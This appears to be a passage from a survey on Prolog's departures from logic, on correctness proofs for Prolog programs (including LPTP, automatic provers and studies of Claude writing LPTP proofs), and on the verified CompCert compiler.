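These clauses have the same least model as before, but the query `?- path(a, b).` now never produces an answer. To prove `path(a, b)`, Prolog first tries to prove `path(a, Y)`, for which it tries to prove another goal of the same form, and so on until memory runs out. If `path(X, X)` comes first, the query succeeds, but `?- path(b, a).`, which should fail, runs forever.

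The order of goals also matters. In *Denotational and Operational Semantics for Prolog*, Debray and Mishra compare two list-reversing programs that differ only in the order of two goals in one clause. Both turn [1,2] into [2,1]. If the user then asks for another answer, one program reports that there is none and the other never stops.

Depth-first search is incomplete because it can miss answers, but it is still sound because every answer Prolog finds follows from the rules. A breadth-first search, which advances all the possibilities in turn, would eventually find every answer, but it has to store all the possibilities. Some Prolog systems offer a compromise called tabling, which records goals and their answers so that a repeated goal does not start the same search again. With tabling, the left-recursive program above stops.

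### The missing occurs check

Logicians often write the natural numbers as 0, s(0), s(s(0)) and so on, where s means "the successor of". One true fact about them is that every number is less than its successor:

```
less(X, s(X)).
```

The query `?- less(Y, Y).` tests whether some number is less than itself. Unification sets Y equal to X, then tries to set X equal to s(X). This should fail, because no finite expression equals its own successor. Detecting the problem requires checking whether a variable occurs inside the expression it is about to be bound to. Most Prolog systems omit this occurs check by default, so they bind X to s(X), which creates a circular structure in memory, and the query succeeds.

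This result is unsound, because Prolog has "proved" something that the program does not imply. Implementers accept this because skipping the occurs check makes Prolog faster. Giving a variable a value normally takes one short operation, however large the value is, but the occurs check may have to search the whole value. In most programs the check would never find anything. Programmers who need it can call a separate predicate, `unify_with_occurs_check`, but they have to know where it is needed.

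A language designer could also allow circular expressions and treat them as infinite ones. Then X = s(X) would have a solution and the query's answer would be correct, but the program would no longer be about the natural numbers.

### Cut

The cut, written `!`, is a goal that always succeeds. After Prolog reaches a cut in a clause, it will not try the remaining clauses for the goal it was trying to prove, or look for further solutions to the goals to the left of the cut.

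Programmers have good reasons to want this. Paulson and Smith point out that a cut can make a search exponentially faster, and that it frees the memory in which Prolog records the choices it might return to. It is also a convenient way to choose between cases. The following program is supposed to find the larger of two numbers:

```
max(X, Y, X) :- X >= Y, !.
max(X, Y, Y).
```

For `?- max(5, 2, M).` the first clause gives M = 5, and the cut stops Prolog from trying the second clause, which would give M = 2. But the query `?- max(5, 2, 2).` also succeeds. It does not unify with the head of the first clause, where the third argument must equal the first, so Prolog never reaches the cut, and the query matches the second clause.

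A usual repair is to delay the output until after the cut:

```
max(X, Y, Z) :- X >= Y, !, Z = X.
max(X, Y, Y).
```

The query `?- max(5, 2, 2).` now fails, as it should. However, the second clause still means that the larger of any two numbers is the second one. The program works only because the cut prevents Prolog from using this false rule when the first number is larger. In the pure version, the first clause has no cut and the second has the condition X < Y. Both clauses are then true, but the program needs a second comparison.

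A cut only discards parts of the search, so in a program without negation every answer still follows from the clauses as written. Even the wrong answer to `?- max(5, 2, 2).` follows from the second clause. Discarding alternatives can lose answers, which is a loss of completeness. The cut does more damage to the program's logical reading, because programmers come to rely on it and write clauses that are false without it, so the program can't serve as its own specification.

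Andrews (2000), in *The Witness Properties and the Semantics of the Prolog Cut*, gives an example that is strange under any reading. The program includes these clauses:

```
p(b, Y) :- q(Y), !, r(Y).
p(X, Y).
q(c).
q(d).
r(d).
```

The query `?- p(b, d).` succeeds because `q(d)` and `r(d)` are both facts. The query `?- p(b, Y).`, which tests whether `p(b, Y)` holds for some Y, fails even though `p(b, d)` succeeds. Prolog finds Y = c first, the cut then discards the alternative Y = d and the second clause for `p`, and `r(c)` fails.

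A "soft cut" avoids this by discarding only the later clauses and keeping the other solutions to the goals on its left. It has a logical reading, but it cannot express requests like "the first prime above 100", which require discarding the other solutions. Andrews proposed a compromise, the firm cut, which can select a first solution but restricts which variables may lack a value when a program uses it.

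### Negation as failure

Horn clauses can state that something is true, but not that something is false. Programs constantly need the negative, for example to check that a name is not in a list. Prolog supplies it with `\+`. The goal `\+ G` succeeds if Prolog tries to prove G and fails, and it fails if Prolog can prove G. Apt and Teusink, in *Comparing Negation in Logic Programming and in Prolog*, give the definition, which uses the cut:

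```
neg(X) :- X, !, fail.
neg(X).
```

If X succeeds, the cut removes the second clause and `fail` makes the whole goal fail. Otherwise the second clause succeeds. Even without the cut, this definition would be outside ordinary predicate logic, because X stands for a whole statement and variables in predicate logic can stand only for objects.

The rules of a program do not imply any negative statement. In the first example, `path(b, a)` is absent from the least model but true in the model that contains all eight atoms, so the rules do not imply that it is false. Answering yes to `?- \+ path(b, a).` requires the closed-world assumption, which treats everything the rules do not imply as false. Hewitt reports that Planner's critics satirised the same device as "the less that can proved, the more that can be assumed!" The assumption suits a timetable, where a train that is not listed does not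 run, but it would be a bad one for a list of known criminals.

In 1978 Keith Clark gave negation as failure a logical justification. He read the clauses for each predicate as a complete definition, with "if and only if" in place of "if". Under this reading, if the search for a proof of a ground atom ends in failure, that failure proves the atom is false. A search for a proof of G that never ends establishes nothing about `\+ G`, Prolog's negation of G. The goal must also contain no variables when Prolog negates it, and standard Prolog does not enforce this.

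Two facts are enough to show the consequences:

```
q(a).
r(b).
```

The query `?- r(X), \+ q(X).` searches for something that has property r but not property q. Prolog finds X = b, fails to prove `q(b)`, and gives the correct answer. If the goals are reversed, the query `?- \+ q(X), r(X).` fails. X has no value yet, so Prolog checks whether anything has property q, finds `a`, and rejects the query. In logic, "A and B" means the same as "B and A", but here the order determines whether Prolog finds the answer.

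So far this is only a lost answer, but a second negation can turn it into a false one. Suppose the program also has the rule

```
found :- \+ q(X), r(X).
```

Since b has property r but not q, `found` should be true. Prolog fails to prove it for the reason just given, so it answers yes to `?- \+ found.` Applying negation to goals with unbound variables makes Prolog both incomplete and unsound.

*Prolog for Verification, Analysis and Transformation Tools* (Leuschel 2020) recommends avoiding Prolog's negation, `\+`, when a program has to reason about negative statements. The programmer can instead write a separate predicate for when a statement is false, with rules such as "A and B is false if A is false or B is false". Prolog can then search for values that make a statement false, which `\+` cannot do. However, the programmer must keep these rules consistent with the rules for when a statement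 is true.

### Variables, arithmetic, memory and output

Leuschel gives two tests for whether a predicate behaves like a statement in logic. First, giving a variable its value before the call must have the same effect as giving it afterwards. Second, putting the call before `fail` must have the same effect as putting it after `fail`. Negation as failure breaks the first test, and so do several other extralogical features. A feature is extralogical if its effect depends on execution and has no meaning in the underlying logic.

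The predicate `var` succeeds if its argument has no value yet. The query `?- var(X), X = 1.` succeeds, while `?- X = 1, var(X).` fails. No logical relation could behave this way, because "has no value yet" describes a moment in the computation rather than the object X stands for. Programmers use `var` to choose a fast method for the case at hand. For example, an addition predicate can subtract when the sum is known and one of the numbers is missing. Programmers who use `var` carefully can still write predicates that behave logically as a whole.

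Ordinary arithmetic in Prolog works in one direction. The goal `Y is X + 1` calculates the right-hand side, so X must already have a value. The query `?- X = 2, Y is X + 1.` gives Y = 3, but with the goals reversed Prolog stops with an error. The query `?- 15 is X + Y.` also produces an error, although many pairs of numbers add up to 15. Using the processor's own arithmetic gives programmers the speed they wanted but sacrifices completeness. After an error, the user at least knows that the question remains open, which a false "no" would hide.

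Leuschel shows one remedy, an addition predicate that waits until two of its three numbers are known. Given the equations x + y = z, z + 1 = x and x + 10 = 20, in that order, it postpones the first two, obtains x = 10 from the third, and then finds z = 9 and y = −1. Modern Prolog systems also include libraries that solve a wider range of arithmetic constraints.

The predicates `assert` and `retract` add and remove program clauses at run time. They let a program remember a result, count events or maintain a database. Suppose the predicate `seen` may change and has no facts yet. Then `?- seen(a), assert(seen(a)).` fails, while `?- assert(seen(a)), seen(a).` succeeds. Afterwards `?- seen(a).` succeeds by itself, and backtracking does not undo the change. Whether an answer follows from the program now depends on which version of the program is meant, and a proof about the clauses in the source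 file may not apply to the clauses that produced the answer.

Input and output fail Leuschel's second test. `?- write(hello), fail.` prints `hello` and then fails, while `?- fail, write(hello).` prints nothing, even though both are false when read as logic. Every useful program needs output, so no useful program can be read purely as logic unless the language represents the outside world in some other way.

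### Paulson and Smith's critique, and "logic plus control"

Paulson and Smith argued that programmers who wanted logic could not just stay within pure Prolog, because existing Prolog systems had no pure part. Even a program without cuts, negation or arithmetic runs with depth-first search and no occurs check.

They also argued that few logic programs were both pure and useful. Kowalski's example for the Royal Society was a sorting program that repeatedly swaps any two out-of-order elements. Its logic is correct, but it does not specify which pair to swap, so the search is enormous, and a naive implementation copies the whole list at every swap. The programs in Christopher Hogger's book on pure logic programming mostly reversed lists and searched them for elements. By comparison, an introduction to pure functional programming, in which programs consist of mathematical functions, included a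 game-playing search, a data-compression code and a program that prints calendars. The standard Prolog textbook, by Clocksin and Mellish, contained a wide range of programs, but many used extralogical predicates.

This is an argument from the published examples of its time, so it cannot show that useful pure programs are impossible. Paulson and Smith's other argument does not depend on which examples people published. It concerns the idea that a program is correct if its clauses are true. Take the statement that X is a natural number if and only if its successor is. This is true, and from it one can derive the following program for recognising natural numbers:

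```
nat(X) :- nat(s(X)).
```

The rule `nat(X) :- nat(s(X))` is true, but a program containing only this rule proves nothing. To prove `nat(0)`, Prolog tries `nat(s(0))`, then `nat(s(s(0)))`, and never reaches a fact. The program's least model is empty. The useful program has two other true clauses, `nat(0)` and `nat(s(Y)) :- nat(Y)`. True clauses guarantee only that a pure program gives no wrong answers, which corresponds to partial correctness. Showing that it gives the right answers requires a separate argument.

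Paulson and Smith concluded that people should read a logic program as an inductive definition, a list of rules for generating a set, rather than as a set of statements about the world. The good program then defines the natural numbers and the bad one defines the empty set. This view explains why negation as failure feels natural to programmers, since an object that the rules never generate is simply not in the set. It fits the least-model theorem well, but it does not address cut or the missing occurs check. Paulson and Smith also acknowledged that it is wrong wherever the closed-world assumption is wrong.

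Kowalski had published the standard defence of logic programming in 1979, in the article "Algorithm = Logic + Control". The article divides an algorithm into a logic component, which determines what it computes, and a control component, which determines how the computer uses that logic to find answers. The sorting program above supplies the logic, and a rule for choosing the next pair to swap would be control. A programmer could first get the logic right and then improve the control without affecting the answers.

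The equation describes some of Prolog's departures from logic well. The two list-reversing programs have the same logic and different control, so one can show that their answers are correct without considering the search, and then examine the search to see whether they stop. Later proof methods for Prolog programs use this division. The equation also fits a cut that only saves time. But the cut in the `max` program is part of the logic, because removing it changes what the program computes. The missing occurs check is also not a matter of control, since it lets unification succeed where there is no solution. And a program that uses `assert` changes its logic while it runs. Kowalski's defence therefore fits an ideal logic language better than it fits Prolog. He agreed that in the longer term people needed better languages that did not rely on extralogical features for efficiency.

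### Gödel and Mercury

Two languages of the 1990s were designed to meet that need. Patricia Hill and John Lloyd created one of them, Gödel, and described it in a 1994 book. One of its main changes was to postpone a negated goal until all its variables have values. For the query asking for an X without property q but with property r, Gödel first finds X = b from the second goal and then tests `q(b)`, so the order of the goals no longer matters.

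The drawback is that some computations stop without an answer. If the query is only "find an X without property q", nothing gives X a value, so the negated goal never runs. Logicians call this floundering. Leuschel explains that the user then does not know whether the query follows from the program. Gödel gave up some answers to avoid false ones, which is a reasonable tradeoff if soundness matters most. It also replaced the cut with a more disciplined operator for discarding alternatives, which could still lose answers but left the clauses with their ordinary meaning.

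Mercury, which Zoltan Somogyi and colleagues at the University of Melbourne presented in 1996, moves much of the work to the compiler. The programmer declares the type of each argument, which arguments are inputs and which are outputs, and how many solutions a predicate can have. The compiler rejects any program that violates its declarations, and it can reorder goals so that each value is available before it is used. Because the compiler tracks where every value comes from, the program never has to unify two partly unknown expressions, and the circular structures that the occurs check would catch do not arise. For output, a predicate takes a value representing the state of the outside world and returns a new one, so printing becomes a relation between two states. Mercury has no cut and no `assert`. A Mercury program can still run forever, but the results it computes match the logical meaning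 of its clauses.

In exchange, Mercury gave up much of Prolog's flexibility. Körner and colleagues do not count it as a Prolog, because it uses pattern matching instead of unifying arbitrary expressions. They propose a test in which a two-line predicate for joining lists must answer any query, however incomplete its arguments. One query joins a list of unknown length that begins with X to the list [c], and requires the result to be [Z, Z, Z]. Prolog infers that every unknown element must be c. Mercury cannot run such queries, because they have no fixed inputs and outputs. Andrews adds that Mercury's choice construct, a soft cut, cannot select the first solution to a goal and discard the rest, which Prolog programmers often want to do.

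Most people who wanted a logic language stayed with Prolog and handled its impure features by convention. Leuschel, who has used Prolog for decades to build verification tools, advises writing a core of predicates that pass the two tests and keeping impure features for tasks such as error messages and input and output. Leuschel sometimes allows a shortcut even inside the core, because it makes the code shorter and faster and a purely logical version may not be worth the effort. A reader can treat such a core as a set of logical rules if the programmer has followed the convention, but standard Prolog does not check this.

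## What has been proved about Prolog programs

Even when programmers keep the core of a Prolog program pure, as Leuschel advises, someone still has to prove that its rules give the right answers and that Prolog finds them. Apt's *Declarative Programming in Prolog* traces work on such proofs back to Keith Clark and Sten-Åke Tärnlund's *A First Order Theory of Data and Programs* (1977) and Clark's more extensive report of 1979.

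By the early 1990s other styles of programming had widely known proof methods, but logic programming did not. Apt blamed two often-repeated claims, both of which he strongly disagreed with. One was that a well-written Prolog program is obviously correct because it is its own specification. The other was that a correctness proof would be so obscure that it would be less convincing than the program itself.

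### Five properties to prove

An imperative program gives one result for each input, so partial correctness only has to establish that the result is right. A Prolog query can have many answers or none. Drabent (2011), in *Logic + control*, therefore divides partial correctness into two properties: every answer is right, and no required answer is missing. Adding termination, absence of run-time errors and safe use of negation makes five, and ordinary Prolog can violate each of them:

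| Property | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Every answer is right (correctness) | `less(Y, Y)` succeeds without the occurs check |
| No required answer is missing (completeness) | `p(b, Y)` fails because of a cut, although `p(b, d)` succeeds |
| The search ends (termination) | The left-recursive `path` program runs forever |
| No run-time errors occur | `15 is X + Y` stops with an error |
| Prolog negates only goals without variables (safe negation) | `\+ q(X), r(X)` fails although b is an answer |

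Let the specification S be the set of ground atoms that should be true, and let M be the program's least model. The program is correct if M ⊆ S and complete if S ⊆ M.

Clark's method proves correctness by checking one rule at a time. A program is correct if every rule whose conditions are in S also has its conclusion in S. For completeness, Drabent requires every atom in S to be the conclusion of some rule whose conditions are in S. This completeness condition is not enough by itself. Suppose S contains `nat(0)`, `nat(s(0))` and so on, and the program is the single rule `nat(X) :- nat(s(X))`. The program passes both tests, because the rule's conclusion is in S whenever its condition is, and each atom in S follows from another in S, as `nat(0)` does from `nat(s(0))`. But the search never ends, so the program never proves anything.

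Drabent's theorem therefore assumes termination. If a program passes the completeness test and the search for a query ends, Prolog has found every required answer to that query. One way to prove termination is to give each ground atom a natural number, its level, and show that the conditions of every rule have lower levels than its conclusion. For the useful natural-number program, `nat(0)` and `nat(s(Y)) :- nat(Y)`, the level of `nat(t)` can be the number of times `s` occurs in `t`. No such levels exist for the useless rule, because they would have to keep falling forever.

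An exact specification is often awkward to write. This is the usual program for joining two lists:

```
append([], Ys, Ys).
append([X|Xs], Ys, [X|Zs]) :- append(Xs, Ys, Zs).
```

The usual `append` program accepts `append([a], 1, [a|1])`, although 1 is not a list. Programmers rarely care, because they never ask such a question. Drabent uses two specifications, one for the answers a program must give and a larger one for those it may give. The program's actual answers must include everything in the first and nothing outside the second. Apt instead adds a check that the second argument is a list, which makes the program slower but its meaning easy to describe. He then shows that removing the check makes no difference if the query has arguments of the right types.

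### Apt's methods

Apt wanted to find out how much of Prolog could be verified with simple arguments about a program's logical meaning. The methods cover pure Prolog, pure Prolog with arithmetic, and pure Prolog with negation.

One example is a Prolog program that arranges three 1s, three 2s and so on up to three 9s in a row, with exactly i numbers between successive occurrences of each number i. The program first requires the answer to be a list of 27 elements, then requires the list to contain the pattern for each number. Because Prolog works from left to right, Apt's method requires a goal to have a lower level only when the goals before it are true. The list's length is already fixed at 27 when Prolog looks for the patterns, so the search ends. If the patterns came first, Prolog would search a list of unknown length and could go on forever.

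To find the answers, Apt uses a theorem about programs that terminate on every ground query. The least model of such a program is the only model in which every atom is the conclusion of a rule with true conditions. A person can therefore guess the model, usually from the specification, and check the guess against the rules. If the model contains only finitely many answers to a query, Prolog computes exactly those. The puzzle has six solutions, so Prolog finds all six. This last result doesn't apply to a query with infinitely many ground answers, such as one that joins two lists that contain variables.

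Arithmetic needs a separate proof. A Quicksort program stops with an error if its input list contains a variable, because Prolog cannot compare a variable with a number. To prevent this, Apt declares each argument an input or an output, gives it a type, and checks that in every clause each goal receives inputs of the right type from the head of the clause or from earlier goals. If every clause passes, sorting a list of numbers never causes an error. A similar check makes negation safe by requiring every argument of a negated goal to be an input whose value earlier goals supply.

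All of this work was done by hand. Apt wanted it to be easy, and warned that people would ignore a verification method that was too difficult to use informally.

### LPTP, a theorem prover for Prolog

*Formal verification of logic programs* (Stärk, 1997) describes LPTP, a proof assistant for Prolog written in about 6,500 lines of Prolog. The user writes a proof, and LPTP checks it and tries to fill gaps of up to about ten steps.

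LPTP accepts Horn clauses, negation, if-then-else and many built-in predicates, including arithmetic. It excludes the extralogical features `var`, `assert`, `retract` and the cut, and it assumes that Prolog performs the occurs check. Stärk excluded the cut because it can break a property called lifting. Roughly, if a query succeeds for particular values, the same query with variables in their place should find an answer that covers those values. In Andrews's example of a program with a cut, `p(b, d)` succeeds but `p(b, Y)` fails.

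LPTP generates its axioms from the program. It replaces each predicate with three, for success, failure and termination. From the two clauses for natural numbers it obtains:

```
nat_succeeds(x)    iff  x = 0, or x = s(y) and nat_succeeds(y) for some y
nat_fails(x)       iff  x ≠ 0, and for every y, x ≠ s(y) or nat_fails(y)
nat_terminates(x)  iff  for every y, x ≠ s(y) or nat_terminates(y)
```

Further axioms connect success, failure and termination. No goal both succeeds and fails, and a goal that terminates does one or the other. The goal `\+ G` succeeds if G fails, but it counts as terminating only if G terminates and contains no variables. Proving termination therefore also proves that negation is safe. LPTP treats run-time errors in the same way, so a termination proof rules them out too.

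LPTP also generates a rule of induction from the clauses. To prove that every x for which `nat` succeeds has some property, the user proves that 0 has it and that s(y) has it whenever y does. It might seem simpler to use induction over all expressions, but Stärk gives a program for which that would prove something false:

```
q :- r(X).
r(f(X)) :- r(X).
```

If c is the only constant, `r(c)` fails at once, `r(f(c))` fails after one step, and so on. Induction over all expressions would show that `r(x)` terminates for every x, and therefore that `q` terminates, even though `q` calls `r` with a variable and runs forever. With Stärk's axioms, LPTP can prove termination only for goals that do terminate. Once the user has proved termination, theorems about success and failure also hold for Prolog's actual search.

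Termination in LPTP means that the search for all answers ends, whatever order the clauses are in. This excludes programs that stop only because their clauses are in a certain order, and programs that produce answers indefinitely until the user stops them. Stärk found that most goals terminate in this sense. Without built-in predicates, LPTP's axioms are as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for natural numbers, so some programs terminate although LPTP cannot prove it. Stärk thought that such programs do not occur in practice.

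The largest program verified with LPTP is a parser for standard Prolog, which turns a sequence of symbols into a tree. The program and its specification are 635 lines long and the proof is 13,128 lines, or 133 pages, about 20.7 lines of proof for each line of program and specification. The system's own overview, *LPTP*, puts the work at three weeks. The theorems include:

- The parser accepts a sequence of symbols exactly when the grammar of the Prolog standard allows it.
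- If the operators satisfy the standard's conditions, no sequence has more than one tree.
- Writing a tree out as symbols and parsing them again gives the same tree.

A smaller project had a similar ratio. Patrik Fuhrer and Rene Lehmann verified a program that inserts an element into an AVL tree, a search tree in which the two sides of every node have nearly equal heights. The program and specification have 137 lines, and the proof has 2,903. It shows that the insertion always succeeds and terminates, and that the new tree is balanced, ordered, and contains exactly the old elements and the new one.

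LPTP's specifications are largely Prolog predicates, so a correctness proof often shows that two Prolog programs agree. Joshua Turner objected to verification on these grounds in 1979. Proving agreement is worthwhile for the parser, because its specification is a grammar that people can check against the published standard, while the program has to parse without trying alternatives. But the proof would not detect a rule that was copied incorrectly from the standard into the grammar.

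### Automatic provers and a language model

Thirty years later LPTP still runs, and computers have become much better at finding proofs. *Automated Theorem Proving for Prolog Verification* (Mesnard, Marianne and Payet, 2026) translates Stärk's axioms into a standard format for two automatic provers, E and Vampire. It tests the provers on about 400 properties from LPTP's library (the paper's results table adds up to 463), covering arithmetic, lists, sorting and a program that recognises tautologies.

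With a limit of one minute per property, the two provers together proved an average of 83 percent of the properties across eleven libraries. That average counts each library equally, although one has 91 properties and another only three. Counting each property equally gives about 91 percent. Even with a limit of one second, the average across libraries was about 76 percent. Most of the failures in the two weakest libraries occurred because the translation cannot handle predicates that call each other, as in the program for greatest common divisors, or nested inductions, which the Ackermann function needs.

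The provers achieved these rates with human help, so the rates don't show that a computer could have verified the programs alone. Stärk and LPTP's other users had already divided the proofs into manageable lemmas, and the provers could use all the earlier lemmas as axioms when they attempted each one. Mesnard and colleagues suggest that this contributed to the success rate. LPTP cannot check the proofs that E and Vampire find, because they are in a different form, so a user has to trust those provers as well.

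A language model can write proofs in LPTP's format. In *Case study*, Mesnard, Payet and Vanhoof (2026) used Anthropic's model Claude to help prove that the square root of 2 is irrational. They wrote the outline and asked Claude for the lemmas. When LPTP rejected a proof, they sent Claude the first incorrect step. Claude proved many lemmas directly and others after this feedback, but it needed a hint to prove that p is even if p² is even.

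The researchers then considered a Prolog query that searches all pairs of whole numbers for a fraction equal to the square root of 2. The search never ends, so running the query cannot show that no such fraction exists. Claude planned to prove that the query fails, which is impossible in LPTP because a query fails only if its search ends. After the researchers explained the difference between failing and not succeeding, Claude proved that the query does not succeed.

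A second paper with the same main title, by Mesnard, Marianne and colleagues (2026), covers more typical programs, taken from the Ninety-Nine Prolog Problems, a well-known set of exercises of which 88 survive. Claude solved the first 33, writing 150 lines of Prolog, 508 tests and 257 lemmas with about 11,800 lines of proof. Each exercise took between 15 minutes and several hours. LPTP checked every proof, and the researchers read the programs and the statements of the lemmas.

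Claude's programs could not use the cut or any built-in predicate except equality, negation and if-then-else. Numbers therefore had to be written as expressions such as s(s(0)) for 2, which would make calculations with large numbers very slow. The programs often looked quite different from published solutions to the same exercises, which very frequently use impure features.

The proof is about 79 times as long as the code, compared with about 21 times for Stärk's parser. The figures are not directly comparable, because Stärk's count includes the specification and the researchers asked Claude to prove the same list of properties for each program.

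Claude needed the most help in stating what a program should compute. For the exercise of finding the last element of a list, it first proved seven statements about termination, types, membership in the list, and the existence and uniqueness of a result. A program that checked that its input was a list and then returned the first element would satisfy all seven. The researchers then asked how the predicate was connected with `append`. In response, Claude proved a statement that rules out such a program: x is the last element of a list exactly when the list consists of some other list followed by [x].

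For the exercise on prime factors, the researchers again had to ask for the important properties in ordinary language. The resulting theorems are much stronger than a type check. For every positive whole number, the program finds exactly one list, and that list consists of primes in ascending order whose product is the original number.

### The SAT solver of Howe and King

The program that Drabent verified is a 22-line solver by Jacob Howe and Andy King for satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can have values that make the formula true. LPTP could not accept this program because the program uses `nonvar`, the opposite of `var`, and postpones some of its goals.

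The solver represents "x or not y" as the list `[true-X, false-Y]`. Each pair gives the value that would make that part of the clause true, followed by the variable. A clause is true if at least one pair has equal sides, and a formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. Drabent begins with a simple logic program:

```
sat_cnf([]).
sat_cnf([Clause|Clauses]) :- sat_cl(Clause), sat_cnf(Clauses).
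sat_cl([Pol-Pol|Pairs]).
sat_cl([H|Pairs]) :- sat_cl(Pairs).
```

The third line makes a pair equal by giving its variable the required value, and the fourth skips a pair. For the formula "(x or not y) and not x", Prolog first tries x = true, which makes the second clause false, so it backtracks and reaches the solution in which both variables are false. Drabent proves correctness and completeness by checking each rule as described above. The program terminates because each rule's conditions concern shorter lists than its conclusion.

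This program is a complete SAT solver, but it is slow because it guesses. Howe and King's solver watches two variables in each clause and does not process the clause until one of them has a value. If only one pair remains, the solver immediately gives its variable the value that makes the clause true. To prepare for this, Drabent adds predicates that represent the same clause in different ways, for example with the two watched pairs as separate arguments. The finished logic program has 15 rules, and Drabent checks each one against the specification when adding it.

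The new program differs in meaning from the first. The first accepts `sat_cl([true-true|1])`, in which the rest of the clause is not a list, and the new one does not. Both accept everything a solver must accept and nothing it must reject, so both solve SAT. A method that required each version to have exactly the same meaning as the last would have rejected this change.

Drabent then adds the control, part of which postpones a goal until a watched variable has a value. This cannot produce a wrong answer, but every remaining goal might end up postponed. The formula "x or not y" alone would cause this, since nothing gives either variable a value. The solver therefore also takes a list of the formula's variables and eventually makes each one true or false. Drabent proves that no search gets stuck this way if the list contains all the variables.

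The other addition skips parts of the search. In the logic program, two rules handle a clause with a watched pair P1-V1:

```
sat_cl5a(V1, P1, V2, P2, Rest) :- V1 = P1.
sat_cl5a(V1, P1, V2, P2, Rest) :- sat_cl3(Rest, V2, P2).
```

The final program combines them:

```
sat_cl5a(V1, P1, V2, P2, Rest) :-
    ( V1 = P1 -> true ; sat_cl3(Rest, V2, P2) ).
```

If V1 equals P1, the clause is already true and Prolog skips the rest of it. Skipping alternatives can only remove answers, so the program remains correct, but its completeness has to be proved again. If V1 had no value, the test V1 = P1 would succeed by giving V1 the value P1, and Prolog would lose every solution in which V1 has the other value. Drabent proves that V1 always has a value when Prolog reaches this point. If V1 equals P1, the first of the two original rules gives all the required answers, and if it doesn't, only the second can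 give any.

The solver uses `nonvar` to select a watched variable that has a value. `nonvar` has no logical meaning, but it only chooses between two rules that treat the pairs in opposite orders, and either rule would find all the required answers. Drabent also proves that the solver never needs the occurs check, so the solver is safe on Prolog systems that omit the check.

Most of the proof is about logic and only a fairly short part is about execution, so Kowalski's division of an algorithm into logic and control works well for this program. The proof is on paper, and in Drabent's account no proof assistant has checked it. The program has 22 lines, and Drabent knew of no other published proof based mainly on logical meaning for a practical logic program of at least that size. Such proofs had therefore covered little of the Prolog used in practice.

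### Cut, compilers and Ciao's assertions

If-then-else is easier to handle than the cut because it affects only the choice between its own branches. A cut affects the whole predicate that contains it, so a proof has to account for the order of clauses and the state of the search. Drabent has published a separate method for handling the cut directly, and describes this method as more complicated.

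Any proof about a Prolog program also depends on the system that runs it. Many Prolog compilers translate programs into instructions for the Warren Abstract Machine, an imaginary computer that David Warren designed in 1983. David Russinoff published a correctness proof for such a compiler in 1992. Egon Börger and Dean Rosenzweig later covered a larger part of Prolog, including the cut, by turning a description of Prolog's search into the machine in twelve small steps. When Gerhard Schellhorn and Wolfgang Ahrendt checked the first six steps with KIV, a proof assistant, they found that the original proof sketches relied on many unstated assumptions. These proofs show that compilation preserves a program's behaviour, which is useful even for impure programs, but they don't show that the program does what its programmer intended.

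Ciao, a Prolog system by Manuel Hermenegildo and colleagues, offers an alternative to full proof that takes less work. Programmers can add assertions to a predicate, for example that it must receive a list of numbers and will return another. Ciao then analyses the program using abstract interpretation, which follows general descriptions such as "a list of numbers" through the program instead of particular values. If the analysis proves an assertion, that assertion needs no further check, and if it disproves one, the programmer gets an error message. Ciao can check the remaining assertions while the program runs. Like a test, such a check covers only the inputs that occur, but programmers can use it on code that would take too much work to prove.

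Mesnard and colleagues note that analysis tools, including Ciao's, can produce more precise results than Claude for properties such as types and termination. But these tools usually have no built-in way to describe what a program should compute, because that differs from one program to the next.

### Why so few programs have proofs

Much ordinary Prolog falls outside the subset that LPTP accepts. Published solutions to beginners' exercises often use features that LPTP rejects, and larger programs also need input, output and often a database that changes as the program runs. However, a 635-line parser fitted within the subset, and Drabent verified a program outside it. Programmers who wanted proofs could have written more of their code in a form suited to proof.

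The effort was considerable but does not seem prohibitive. Three weeks of work on the parser is reasonable if many people will rely on it, but that much work may not be worthwhile for a program that changes every month. Automatic provers and language models have since reduced the work, at least for small programs.

Specifications were a more serious obstacle. The parser had an international standard, sorting and balanced trees have short definitions, and SAT has an exact mathematical meaning. Most programs have no comparable specification. When Claude worked on the exercises, it needed the most guidance on what to prove, which suggests that this obstacle becomes more visible as proofs become easier to produce.

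Lack of demand probably mattered most. LPTP could already handle a useful program in 1997, yet neither Drabent nor Mesnard and colleagues report a larger Prolog proof since then. The examples come from researchers who wanted to test a method, and none of these papers mentions a customer who needed a verified Prolog program. The belief that Prolog programs are their own specifications may have reduced demand further, since it gave programmers a reason to think their programs were correct without a proof.

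## The CompCert compiler

A compiler is a better candidate for proof than most Prolog programs. Many people rely on the same compiler, and an error in it can make a program misbehave even if its source code was proved correct. The requirement that the compiled program behave as the source program does is also easy to express, but making it exact takes long mathematical definitions of both the source language and the processor's instructions.

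Xavier Leroy, of the French research institute INRIA, led the development of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of this requirement. The first public release came in 2008. The developers wrote most of the compiler in Rocq, a proof assistant then called Coq, whose language can express both programs and proofs about them. Rocq translates the programs into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, and an OCaml compiler turns the result into an executable program.

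### The theorem

Suppose a C program p has no undefined behaviour, and CompCert translates it into an assembly program t without reporting an error. CompCert's correctness theorem is that every observable behaviour of t is then one that p allows. A program's observable behaviour is whether it stops and how it interacts with the outside world, for instance by calling a library function that prints text.

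The word "allows" is necessary because C leaves some choices to the compiler. For example, the C standard does not specify which function runs first in `f() + g()`. If `f` prints "a" and `g` prints "b", the source program allows both "ab" and "ba", so a compiled program that always prints "ba" is correct.

The theorem applies only when compilation succeeds, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. People have to run CompCert on the programs they care about to find out whether it accepts them.

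*Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) shows how the developers divided compilation into steps. CompCert takes a program through nine intermediate languages between C and assembly. One step moves side effects out of expressions, another chooses processor instructions, and another lays out each function's memory. Proving that each step preserves the program's behaviour proves that the whole chain does.

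Some steps use unverified code. Register allocation, which chooses the values to keep in the processor's few fast storage locations, uses an OCaml program that may give a wrong answer. Since 2013, according to the project news on the CompCert site, the compiler has checked the allocator's result after each run. Only the checker needs to be verified, because a bad allocation then stops the compilation instead of producing wrong code.

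Leroy put CompCert's total at 50,000 lines of Coq and four person-years of work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives 42,000 lines and about three person-years, figures that probably describe an earlier version.

### A wrong program, compiled correctly

This C function is supposed to return the last of the first n elements of an array:

```c
int last(int a[], int n) { return a[n]; }
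```

C numbers array elements from 0, so `last(a, n)` should return `a[n-1]`, but it returns `a[n]`. If the array holds the numbers 1 to 10, `last(a, 5)` returns 6 instead of 5. CompCert's theorem guarantees that the compiled program also returns 6, because that is what the source code means.

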